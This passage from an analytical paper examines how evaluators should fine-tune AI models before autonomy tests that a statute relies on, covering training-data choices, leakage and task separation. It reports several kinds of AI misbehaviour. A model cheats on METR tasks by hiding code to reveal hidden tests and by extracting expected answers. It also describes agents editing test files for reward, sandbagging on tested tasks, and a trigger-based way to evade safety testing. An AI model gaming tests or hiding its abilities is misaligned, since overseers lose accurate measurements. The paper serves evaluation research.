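*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to describe this change by sorting tasks according to a model's chance of success. Below a threshold close to zero, success is practically impossible, and above a higher threshold, the model is reliable. On this view, an explanation of the change has to show how training moves a task from the impossible group to the reliable one. An autonomy test counts finished tasks and is supposed to measure whether a model can complete a long series of steps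 without help. For this purpose, it is reasonable to call the improvement from 0.1% to 35% a new ability, even if reinforcement learning only selects among steps the model could already do.

An evaluator can partly check whether a model had an ability before fine-tuning by giving the base model many attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, and that success would show that it could already produce the solution. But this test can be too generous. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question will get it right at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random and could therefore produce any answer eventually, yet has almost no abilities. They conclude that an ability requires reliable success, and one success in 1,000 attempts is far from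 reliable.

A developer whose model succeeds 0.1% of the time therefore has a strong defence under a statute limited to present abilities, even if reinforcement learning only selects among behaviours the model can already produce. Under the wider "easily" wording, it matters much less whether reinforcement learning selects existing behaviours or teaches new ones, provided modest training can raise the success rate to 35%.

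### From short answers to long agent tasks

EDL depends on the training method as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues note that a high learning rate, which makes large changes to the weights at each step, might lead to a lower final loss but worse predictions during training, while a low learning rate might do the reverse. A careless or biased choice of learning rate could make the quick model in the invented example look more like the slow one. The evaluator should therefore use the same settings for every model it compares, including the control model. A developer might also train its model to resist fine-tuning, so a high EDL should not be enough to clear a model.

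Learning an answer format can look like learning an ability. A model may be able to answer correctly but lose marks because it does not write "The answer is" first. Training on a few examples fixes that, and the score jumps. In the EDL figures, this appears as an early burst of learning unrelated to the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

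Separating style from ability is easy in arithmetic but difficult in a recorded run. The 78 runs that Xiao and colleagues used to train GLM-4.5 averaged about 42,000 tokens each. If an unfamiliar style of writing commands added just 0.01 bits per token, it would add 420 bits to one run. A decision that determined whether the run succeeded might account for only ten. The evaluator could count only the decisions that matter, but the developer might disagree about which those are. General agent tuning beforehand would teach the model the style, but it could also teach part of the ability before the count began.

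Long runs also make the number of examples a poor measure of how much training a model received. The 78 examples contained about 3.3 million tokens in total. If the model took 0.1 bits of useful information from each token, it would have taken in more than 300,000 bits. The evaluator of model A therefore can't show that fine-tuning only revealed an ability by citing the number of examples, 300.

A lower loss does not always mean a better agent. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation*, the smaller models got better at predicting held-out reasoning but gained little or got worse at solving problems. The opposite happened in the simulated worlds of *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, where success often kept rising while the model got worse at predicting held-out runs. EDL subtracts the final loss on held-out examples, so in that experiment it could have fallen, or become negative, while the agent was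 improving. An evaluator should therefore report the number of bits along with how many tasks the model completes at each stage of training.

The measure can also understate a rare but important skill. If a model learns a skill that saves one bit on 5% of the examples, the average improvement is only 0.05 bits per example. The skill might be recovering from a crash, which an agent seldom has to do but must be able to do to finish some long tasks.

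Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for training on examples, and they say that extending it to reinforcement learning will take more work. An evaluator who relied mainly on reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did in its worst-case experiment, could not yet use EDL to show how much the training had taught. If the origin of the ability matters under the statute, the evaluator could also fine-tune a separate copy on recorded runs and apply EDL to that training. This would be only indirect evidence about the first copy, because the two kinds of training may draw on different abilities.

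## Which training data should be allowed?

An evaluator should be allowed to use training data that shows a model how to operate the tools, follow instructions and stop refusing, because it mostly fixes faults that have little to do with ability. Solutions to the test tasks should not be allowed. The model's own successful runs, demonstrations by people, runs by a stronger model, and reinforcement learning are harder cases because they can add new skill as well as bring out skill the model already has. Whether to allow them depends partly on whether the statute covers only what a model can do now or also what someone could easily make it do.

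### Sorting failures before choosing data

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines divide an agent's failures into three types. The evaluator first works on a development set, whose tasks it may study and train for, and then scores the model on a separate test set.

A failure is spurious if it meets three conditions: it doesn't reflect the model's underlying ability, a little training data or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly every other kind of task. For example, the software that runs the agent might cut off the end of the instructions. The evaluator fixes all such failures during development. If one turns up during the test, the evaluator may repair the fault and run the task again, correct the mistake and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.

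A real failure has no obvious fix, and nobody knows whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. For example, a model may struggle to use information from much earlier in a long task. During development, the evaluator makes an honest attempt to fix such problems through training, but a real failure in the test still counts as a failure.

A trade-off is a failure that is easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may make the model worse at another. For example, an agent that checks every step may use up its token budget before it finishes, but if the evaluator trains it to check less, it may miss errors on other tasks. The evaluator can treat trade-offs as spurious, or try to fix the most important ones in development and count any that remain as failures in the test.

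METR published these guidelines as untested guesses and later tried the sorting on 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each run, and METR classified 78 as spurious (51%), 68 as real (45%) and 6 as trade-offs (4%). METR also took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to that point, and had the model choose again until it avoided the mistake. Four of the ten then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model started repeating itself.

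Removing the cause of a spurious failure therefore doesn't guarantee success, and a law should not let the evaluator count such runs as successes. Model A in the invented case fails 80 of 100 tasks as delivered. If 51% of those failures were spurious, counting them all as successes would raise its score from 20 to 61, past the mark of 50. If only four in ten of those runs succeeded after repair, the score would be about 36. Ten hand-picked runs are too few to establish a general rate, so the evaluator should repair the fault and run the task again.

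The guidelines are part of a collection that METR labelled version 0.1 and planned to improve "with explicit versioning". The list of updates on METR's site, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no revision of them, so a legislature that wrote the sorting into law would be adopting an early draft. METR's newer advice, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, concentrates on incidents inside AI companies, whether agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

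### Three failures of model A

Suppose model A leaves out a closing bracket when it calls a tool, and the tool rejects the command. METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. The evaluator can train the model on a few correctly written calls, or change the software so that it reports the error and lets the model try again. The developer would have little reason to object to either. But if the command fails because model A has misunderstood what the tool does, training it on the correct format won't help, and the failure may be real.

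In another run, model A tries one repair, sees that the server is still down and submits its answer with 90% of its token budget left. This is harder to classify because METR counts giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, but counts abandoning a particular approach too easily, or sticking with a hopeless one, as a trade-off. Early submission was a common fault in GPT-4o, accounting for 18 of the 152 mistakes.

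METR's criteria offer some help in identifying a spurious habit. An attentive non-expert should be able to spot the habit, and it should recur in the same direction. The evaluator could train model A to persist and then try it on several kinds of development task. If it finishes more tasks of every kind, the failure was spurious. If it repairs more servers but now wastes its budget on hopeless research questions, the failure was a trade-off. If it keeps going but still can't find an approach to try, the early stop had concealed a real failure.

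Finally, model A deletes a damaged database, treating its replica as a backup. A replica is a live copy that mirrors every change, so the deletion immediately spreads to it. Misunderstanding a technical concept is a real failure in METR's scheme. The evaluator may train the model on database problems during development, but must not correct the mistake during the test. Under a statute limited to present abilities, even the training is questionable, because it could give model A an ability it lacked.

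A developer and a regulator will often want to classify the same failure differently. METR proposes that a third party read the test runs and check that every run counted as a failure has an explanation. It also treats a drop in score after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs as evidence of gaming. Both checks would suit a legal test, although the second only detects gaming in the developer's favour.

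### What each kind of data can repair or add

The kinds of data below run roughly from the least to the most open to challenge.

| Training data | Can repair | Can add | Does the score still describe the delivered model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool formats and instruction following | Malformed commands, ignored instructions | Very little | Yes |
| Removal of refusals | Refusals | Very little | Yes as to ability, no as to willingness |
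| The model's own successful runs on other tasks | Unreliable use of skills it has | Reliability over many steps | Mostly |
| Human demonstrations | Poor working habits | The person's knowledge and methods | Partly |
| Runs by a stronger model | Poor working habits | The stronger model's knowledge and methods | Partly, and less as the gap between the models grows |
| Reinforcement learning in practice environments | Giving up, poor use of tools | New skills, or ways to exploit the scorer | Partly, if the scorers are sound |
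| Solutions to test tasks | Nothing that safer data could not | The answers | No |

OpenAI's worst-case experiment shows how much refusals can distort a score. Wallace and colleagues rewarded the company's open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the full training, which also included biology data and web browsing, the retrained model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

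That result mixes several kinds of data. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method, it asked the company to show which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. OpenAI then published results for a version trained only to stop refusing. An autonomy test should also report a score for such a version, because the gain from removing refusals is the part a developer can least plausibly attribute to teaching the model new abilities.

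The evaluator can train a model on its own successful runs by letting it attempt each practice task several times and keeping the attempts that work. No outside solution enters the data, so the developer has less reason to object, although the training can still make the model succeed often at something it rarely managed before. Someone also has to decide which runs succeeded. If a faulty scorer accepts a run in which the model cheated, the model will learn to cheat.

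Human demonstrations give the model more outside information. An engineer who records a server repair shows the model when to check a log and when to try again, but also what an obscure error message means. If the model already understood the message, the recording may only improve its habits. Otherwise, it may have learned the meaning from the engineer. An evaluator who wants to correct only the model's habits can record demonstrations in subjects the test doesn't cover, though this may not work on a model that sandbags only on the kind of task being tested.

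The availability of experts matters under the wider "easily" wording. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. If the people lawmakers are worried about could not obtain similar demonstrations, a score that depends on those demonstrations overstates the danger from those people.

### Learning from a stronger model

A stronger model can produce thousands of recorded runs for much less than human experts would charge. These runs may also be better suited to training an agent, because an agent produced them. But if the stronger model correctly diagnoses faults that model A could not, training on its runs can pass part of that skill to model A, whose score then depends on both models.

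The result would also depend on the date of the test. Suppose model A scores 45 after training on runs by the best model available in January, and 55 after training on runs by a better model released in June. If the limit is between those scores, model A goes from passing to failing without having changed. That would be unfair to its developer if the statute covers present abilities, but it may be the right result if the statute covers easy modification, because a thief could now train model A on the better model's runs too. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by listing, before the test, the models whose runs may be used for training, and reviewing the list at fixed intervals.

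Training a model to copy other models does not always improve it. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on successful hacking runs by an internal predecessor of OpenAI's o3, but it did not improve. They also tried having the model put the messages in those runs into its own words first, in case the unfamiliar style was the problem, but this made no difference. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' software agent nearly tripled its score by copying two stronger models.

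A stronger model can also set exercises without showing how to solve them. In the biology experiment, METR had recommended training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet, then trained the open-weight model to find them. The model had to work out its own method, so it had less of o3's reasoning to copy. Even after this practice, it stayed below the expert baseline on that kind of problem. An autonomy test could similarly have a strong model break servers for model A to repair, although practice on the kind of task being tested can still teach model A new skills.

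### Reinforcement learning and the scorer

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scorer accepts. Suppose model A has to fix a program in a practice task, and the scorer runs a test file stored in the same folder. Model A could get full marks by editing the file so that every test passes, and training would make it more likely to do so again. If the autonomy test has the same weakness, model A's score will rise even though it is no better at programming. If the test lacks that weakness, the score may fall because the model wastes time looking for it.

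Wallace and colleagues guarded against a simpler kind of cheating. Their model could browse the web while it practised on hacking puzzles, so they used o3 to list the sites with published solutions, then blocked them all. They also blocked pages that contained a puzzle's answer, and most pages that contained its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

By June 2025, METR was reporting increasingly clear cases of models cheating to get impossibly high scores on its tasks. A year later, there was enough cheating to spoil a measurement in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this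 model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
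| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Not given |

A statute restricting models with a horizon of 24 hours or more would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under the second and third treatments but not the first. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several informative long tasks, and its tasks cannot reliably measure a horizon of 270 hours. METR also did not fine-tune the model, so these results show how sensitive a score is to cheating, but they do not show that an evaluator's training would cause cheating.

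Scoring cheating as either failure or success would create a legal problem. Counting it as failure rewards a developer whose model cheats, because the lower score may keep the model out of the restricted class. Counting it as success treats finding a hidden answer as days of skilled work. Finding that answer can take skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR's guidelines allow this when a bug has made the task differ from its specification, or when people find the task significantly easier than the original human attempts suggested. These limits are meant to stop evaluators from dismissing successes they don't like.

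Closing loopholes won't remove every advantage that reinforcement learning brings. A researcher on METR's time-horizon work points out that any task a computer can grade can also serve as a training environment. METR (2026) warns that because developers already train heavily on such tasks, it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. An evaluator who adds more practice of this kind may widen the gap between test scores and real-world performance. Having people grade some of the work, including tasks with vague goals, would help show whether the improvement extends beyond automatically scored exercises.

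### Solutions to the test tasks

METR's ban on training with test solutions should apply to any autonomy test. If a model is trained on solutions to 30 of a test's 100 tasks, it could gain up to 30 points by repeating them. Those points wouldn't measure how it handles unfamiliar tasks, and the evaluator couldn't reliably subtract them, because the model might have solved some of the 30 anyway.

Solutions can also get into a model's original training data by accident, for example through a web page that explains one of the tasks. Before an evaluator throws out a task for this reason, METR asks for specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution or a high score despite visibly poor understanding. A surprisingly good result is not enough, because a developer could then get its model's best results thrown out one by one.

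### Units for a tuning budget

A rule on the kinds of data does not settle how much fine-tuning the evaluator may do. A tuning budget could limit the number of examples, computing power, the number of trained parameters or staff time.

A limit on the number of examples is easy to explain and check. But an evaluator allowed 300 recorded runs could collect 30,000 and keep the 300 that raise the development score most. The limit also doesn't account for how long the runs are or how much expertise went into them. It does little to restrict reinforcement learning, where 300 practice tasks can produce hundreds of thousands of attempts.

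Computing power covers those attempts, and engineers can measure it precisely. The difficulty is that imitation needs so little of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose model A has 100 billion parameters and the 300 runs average 40,000 tokens, or 12 million tokens in total. One pass through them takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10⁷ = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

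A limit of 10²² operations would allow nearly 1,400 passes through the data, or one pass through more than 400,000 different runs, even though it is a thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. A limit low enough to restrict imitation might rule out reinforcement learning altogether. It also would not affect the quality of the data, since learning from an expert's solution takes no more computing power than learning from a bad one of the same length.

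Limiting the number of trained parameters restricts how much new material the model can store, but the model may need very few to learn a habit such as editing the test file. The evaluator could also train 500 small adapters and keep the one that happens to score best.

Staff time is the measure closest to the everyday meaning of "easily". METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars. Under the protocol, elicitation is adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Evaluators don't have to rule out that one of a hundred untested ideas would work. When OpenAI asked for outside advice on its worst-case experiment, it similarly accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain.

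But a team that already has a library of recorded runs and its own reinforcement learning software can do far more in a month than one that starts from nothing, and AI agents can now do some of the work for both. A limit on staff time therefore also has to cover work done before the month begins, perhaps by charging existing data and software to the budget at the price an outsider would pay.

No single unit covers computing power, expertise and data. In its review of the worst-case experiment, METR asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about all three. A statute could name the attacker its test represents and set the budget to match. The budget for a thief with a few thousand dollars might cover public datasets and a small adapter, while a rival company's could include months of reinforcement learning, which would be difficult to call an easy modification.

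## How far apart must training tasks and test tasks be?

If a statute covers only what a model can already do, most test tasks should come from families that the evaluator did not use in training. A task family is a group of tasks solved by the same method, so practice on one helps with the others. If the statute also covers what someone could easily make the model do, the test should also include tasks from the trained families, because anyone who stole the model would train it on the work they wanted done. In both cases, the evaluator should report scores for trained and untrained families separately, because a combined score doesn't show how much the result depended on practice.

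### Four levels of separation

Suppose the evaluator trains a model on a recorded run in which a web server won't start because its disk is full. The test tasks could differ from this one by a little or a lot.

| Separation | Example of a test task | What a higher score after training suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Different instances of one task | The same fault, with other file names | The model can repeat a procedure |
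| Different tasks in a family | A mail server that won't start because of a wrong setting | The model can apply a method to new details, but may have learned the method in training |
| Different families | Speeding up a slow database | The model has skills or working habits that the training did not directly demonstrate |
| Different domains | Planning a business trip on the web | The training fixed a general fault, such as giving up early, or brought out a broad ability |

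The more the training tasks differ from the test tasks, the better an improvement on the test is as evidence that the model already had the ability, but no improvement is weaker evidence that it didn't. For example, if training a model on server repairs doesn't improve its trip planning, it may have needed different examples.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), from Meta and several universities, divide tests more coarsely, into in-domain and cross-domain. For an agent trained to shop on Amazon, shopping on eBay would be an in-domain test and mathematics a cross-domain one. They note that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks comes from in-domain tests.

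The boundary between two task families is a matter of judgement, and the developer and the evaluator will want to draw it in different places. The evaluator should therefore publish the list of families before training starts.

### How far agent training carries over

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* measures how much the distance matters. Xi, Guo and colleagues used five simulated environments, including a web shop, a search tool and a household. They trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, then tested them in all five.

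| Model | Average gain in the trained environment (points) | Average gain in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 50.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 41.5 | 3.4 |

Training carried over well to harder tasks within the same environment. Training the larger model only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer between environments varied widely. Training on search raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because both involve writing good queries and picking out relevant results. But training in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered the shopping score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model had come to rely on the list.

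A low score in an unfamiliar family can therefore mean that the training damaged the model. The evaluator should also score the delivered version on the same tasks, so that a bad choice of training data can't make a capable model look weak.

An evaluator also cannot judge the distance between two tasks by how similar they look. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training in a simulated household did, although the household and the laboratory call for similar actions. How well the training carried over seemed to depend more on how much information the agent had to process at each step and how much planning the tasks required. In their early experiments, scores in unfamiliar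 environments fell while scores in the trained one rose. Adding small irrelevant details to the training environment helped to prevent the drop.

These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the environments are much simpler than an eight-hour computer task. A stronger model may carry over more of its training to different tasks. But the pattern agrees with Lin and colleagues' command-line results, where closely matched runs helped more than a much larger set of related ones.

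### How test content gets into the training

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts, sorts leakage into three routes.

If an evaluator builds a training task and a test task from the same software project, the model can learn during training where the project keeps its settings and which component tends to fail. This can save it hours on the test task, even if it has never seen the solution.

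A test task may also be a near-duplicate of a training task. Software that searches for matching text won't find a reworded task or a dataset derived from the test. It also won't find a public web page that explains how to solve a task without quoting it.

The last route does not require the training and test tasks to share any content. An evaluator who scores many versions of a model on the same test tasks and keeps the best one is using the test to make choices about training. Suppose 20 versions each have a 45% chance of completing any given task. Each version has about an 18% chance of completing at least 50 of 100 tasks. If the results are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 does so.

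*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough check for overlap. The researchers compared each of their 1,535 training tasks with each of 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. They compared the complete instructions but left out the reference answers, the private scoring criteria and the expected outcomes, so two tasks with different instructions and the same solution could have gone undetected. A regulator that holds the solutions to its own test could also compare them with the training solutions.

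### Defences against leakage

Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they help only if the string survives copying and the developer filters out files that contain it. Someone who explains a solution in a blog post is unlikely to include the string.

Newly written tasks protect against earlier leaks. METR tried to write tasks with no solutions on the public web, and still recommends filtering the training data for documents that might contain them. If a model has memorised several tasks, METR suggests that the evaluator may need to write replacements. But writing an eight-hour task and having skilled people attempt it is expensive, and a new task may differ from an old one only in its names.

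The regulator can keep the test set secret. This works well for an open-weight model, which the regulator can run on its own machines. It works less well for a closed model, because tasks sent through an API pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could save them. The regulator would have to either run the test on an isolated machine whose records it controls, or assume the developer has seen every task used and write new ones for that developer's next model.

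One-time scoring is meant to prevent repeated use of the test. The evaluator uses the development set to choose the final copy of the model, fixes the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and only then opens the test. Running each task five times is fine if the evaluator set that number beforehand. Crashes and broken tasks will still force some repeats, and someone outside the evaluation team should approve each repeat.

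The EU Code lists keeping test data out of training as one sign of a valid test, but an evaluator could do that perfectly and still draw training and test tasks from the same sources or score the model on the test tasks repeatedly.

### Close tasks can teach, and distant ones can miss

None of these defences determines how different the two sets of tasks should be. Redwood Research illustrates the dilemma with an extreme example. An evaluator wants to know whether a model could evade safety testing by behaving badly only when it sees the year 2024. If the evaluator trains the model on that task, the model may easily learn the trick. Redwood suspects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn it. If the evaluator trains the model on something less similar, it may perform honestly in training and sandbag only on the test.

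To make sure that training covers any sandbagging, evaluators usually draw the training and test tasks at random from one large pool. With enough tasks, a habit of underperforming will show up in both sets or in neither. But a random draw also puts tasks from the same families in both sets, so the model can learn methods for the test tasks during training. So although a random split is best for catching a dishonest model, it is a poor way to show that an honest model had the ability before training.

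*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn from experience in business tasks, faced much the same problem. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may only mean that the agent reused a template. If the training tasks are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows nothing about the agent, because it had nothing useful to learn from. To avoid both problems, *GDPevo* uses 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five test tasks in one business environment. It spreads simple rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test tasks. For example, one training task might involve a refund limit and another a currency conversion, while a test task requires both.

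*GDPevo* also specifies which scored points in the test have a basis in the training, what knowledge should carry over, and what changes between training and test. An autonomy test could use the same kind of record. A court could then see what the model had a chance to learn in training, though not whether the model already knew it.

A more direct approach is to train two copies of the model, one on close tasks and one on distant tasks, and score both on the same test. If both copies score high, the model probably had most of the ability already. If both score low despite good training data, the model probably lacks the ability. A high score after close training and a low one after distant training is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the skill from the close tasks or may have been hiding it before that training.

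The evaluator can investigate that result by starting again from the delivered model and training it on a single close example. In the auditing game, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points after training on one successful run. A jump that large from one example is stronger evidence of hidden ability than a slow rise over 300 examples, unless the example contains a trick that solves much of the test. Excess description length quantifies this comparison by measuring how much useful information a model takes from its examples.

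### Giving every model the same training

Another response is to accept that training on close tasks prepares a model for the test, and to prepare every model equally. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, using two popular tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For the same computing power, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

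The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same relevant data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test. Most of the apparent progress seems to have come from developers increasingly training their models on the kinds of task in the tests.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, older models fine-tuned on the same data scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than untuned copies of themselves, and the lead disappeared when both groups were fine-tuned. In the second, newer models had no advantage on two other tests until the researchers reformatted the questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers can't easily explain that result, because the content of the questions had not changed.

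The same thing could happen in an autonomy test. A model trained heavily on agent work would be restricted, while a rival developer's equally capable model without that training would not. Fine-tuning both models equally before the test would remove much of that difference.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the idea into a general method and applied it to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models matched, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time instead of 76%.

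Rankings that agree across tests are reassuring for a regulator who can run only one. But applying a statute requires deciding whether a model reaches a fixed mark, and a stable ranking doesn't determine where that mark should be. Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential after adaptation, and they recommend doing so in addition to testing the model as it stands. Their models had at most 14 billion weights, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. They left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

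Even if every model gets the same training, the choice of training data can affect how fair the test is. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its score on the same test varied by more than 16 points. A difference that large could decide whether a model passes, so a regulator would have to fix the training set in advance and publish results for more than one set.

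Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with an answer. The model first trains on that example by reinforcement learning. It then attempts each test question many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer without using the correct one. Wang and Heckel applied this method to a base model and to several versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics. In the original papers, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average, though some of that lead may reflect differences in how the test was run. After Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in the same way, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek's version, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead.

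That exception matters for the evaluator's choice of data because it suggests that copying a stronger model can add reasoning ability that remains after all the models get the same preparation. The method Wang and Heckel used would be hard to apply in an autonomy test. It trains the model on the test questions, although they found almost the same scores when they trained on half the questions and tested on the other half. It also depends on counting identical answers, and two successful server repairs may share almost no commands.

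### Training on some facts and testing on others

Equal training makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show whether the training recovered an ability or taught a new one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish the two for factual knowledge. They investigated whether techniques for making a model forget dangerous information remove it or only make it harder to reach.

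The researchers divided the facts into sets so that learning one set would not help a model guess the facts in another. Knowing the year of one historical event, for example, barely helps with guessing the exact year of an unrelated one. After a model had supposedly forgotten all the facts, they retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Because the retraining could not have taught the model those 157 facts, any it got right (beyond lucky guesses) must have been in the weights already. For facts learned in the model's original training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

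The researchers checked the method with invented birthdays for invented people, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score about 25%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest. Another model had learned the birthdays and was then trained to hide them, which cut its accuracy to 35%. Retraining it on some of the birthdays brought its accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

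A failure to recover accuracy is harder to interpret. With two of the three forgetting techniques, retraining recovered less than 35% of it on the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a brief fine-tuning is shallow and easy to erase. They also warn that a model could store each fact in a different part of its weights, so retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

Autonomy depends mostly on skill, and skills overlap far more than facts such as birthdays do. Deeb and Roger say it would be hard to build independent training and test sets for an ability such as coding, because practice on one problem helps with others. They had to filter skill-based questions out of one of their datasets.

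An evaluator could still use the method for part of a test. Suppose 50 repair tasks each depend on a peculiarity of a different little-known program, and the model has no access to the internet or manuals. Training on 25 of the tasks might improve the model's working habits but couldn't teach it the peculiarities of the other 25 programs. If it then repaired those programs, it must have known their peculiarities before the training or worked them out during the test, and either would count as its own ability. The result would not show where the model got its planning or persistence, which every task requires.

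### Model A's score by family

In the invented case, fine-tuning on 300 recorded runs raised model A's score from 20 to 58 out of 100. Suppose half the test tasks come from families that also appear in those runs, and half from families the evaluator kept out of training. Suppose also that model A and the control, model B, both started with ten successes in each half.

| | Trained families (50 tasks) | Other families (50 tasks) | Total |
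|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as delivered | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Model A, fine-tuned | 36 | 22 | 58 |
| Control model B, as delivered | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Control model B, fine-tuned | 13 | 11 | 24 |

Model A completes 72% of the tasks from families it was trained on and 44% of the tasks from other families. It reaches the statutory mark of 50% overall but not on the unfamiliar families. At these rates, it would reach the mark on any test in which more than about 21% of the tasks come from trained families, so whoever chooses the mix of tasks could decide the verdict without changing the model.

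The 44% is also uncertain, because with 50 tasks its 95% interval runs from about 31% to 58%, which includes the 50% mark. To tell 44% from 50% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 260 unfamiliar tasks. Both the interval and the 260 assume that the tasks are independent. If the 50 tasks come from only five families, and a model that can do one task in a family can usually do the rest, they carry much less information than 50 independent tasks, so the true interval is wider.

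The evaluator could get more from the same test by training a second copy on the other families and testing it on the ones that the first copy practised. Every task would then have a score from a copy that had not trained on its family, giving 100 results on unfamiliar tasks. The second copy's scores would also show whether the evaluator had happened to put easier tasks in one half.

Even with the uncertainty, the 12 extra successes in unfamiliar families are hard to explain by chance. The training helped A with work that the training runs did not demonstrate. These 12 successes are better evidence of ability A already had than the 26 extra successes in the trained families, because A may have achieved many of those 26 using methods it learned from the runs.

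According to METR's guidelines, the evaluator may have fitted the model too closely to the development tasks if it scores much higher on them than on the test, especially if it fails in different ways on the two. METR recommends also testing a version that was fitted less closely, in case the extra training lowered the test score. For example, if a copy of A trained on 100 runs completed 27 of the unfamiliar tasks instead of 22, then 22 would probably underestimate what A can do. A large gap can also arise because the development tasks are easier, or because A is sandbagging in every family that the training didn't reach.

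Model B's results help to rule out the explanation that the 300 runs contained solutions to the test tasks. If they had, B could probably have copied some of them and would have gained more than three tasks in the trained families. METR recommends a broader check of this sort, in which the evaluator applies the whole procedure to a reference model and sees whether the score is reasonable.

A gained 12 unfamiliar tasks and B gained one, but the difference of 11 is not necessarily latent ability. B may learn more slowly than A, or it may lack some basic skill, such as understanding error messages, that a model needs before it can benefit from the runs. In either case, A could have learned from the same runs what B could not. Deeb and Roger had a much better control, because they knew that their comparison model had never seen the birthdays and that nobody could work them out.

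An evaluator could use that idea to measure how quickly A and B learn, by inventing a small command language that neither model has seen and training both on recorded runs that use it. If A masters the language after 50 runs and B needs 500, B's score of 11 is very weak evidence about where A's 22 came from. If they learn it equally fast, slow learning is a poor explanation for B's score, and it is more likely that A already had much of the ability it showed on the unfamiliar tasks.

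## Is the fine-tuned model still the system the law is judging?

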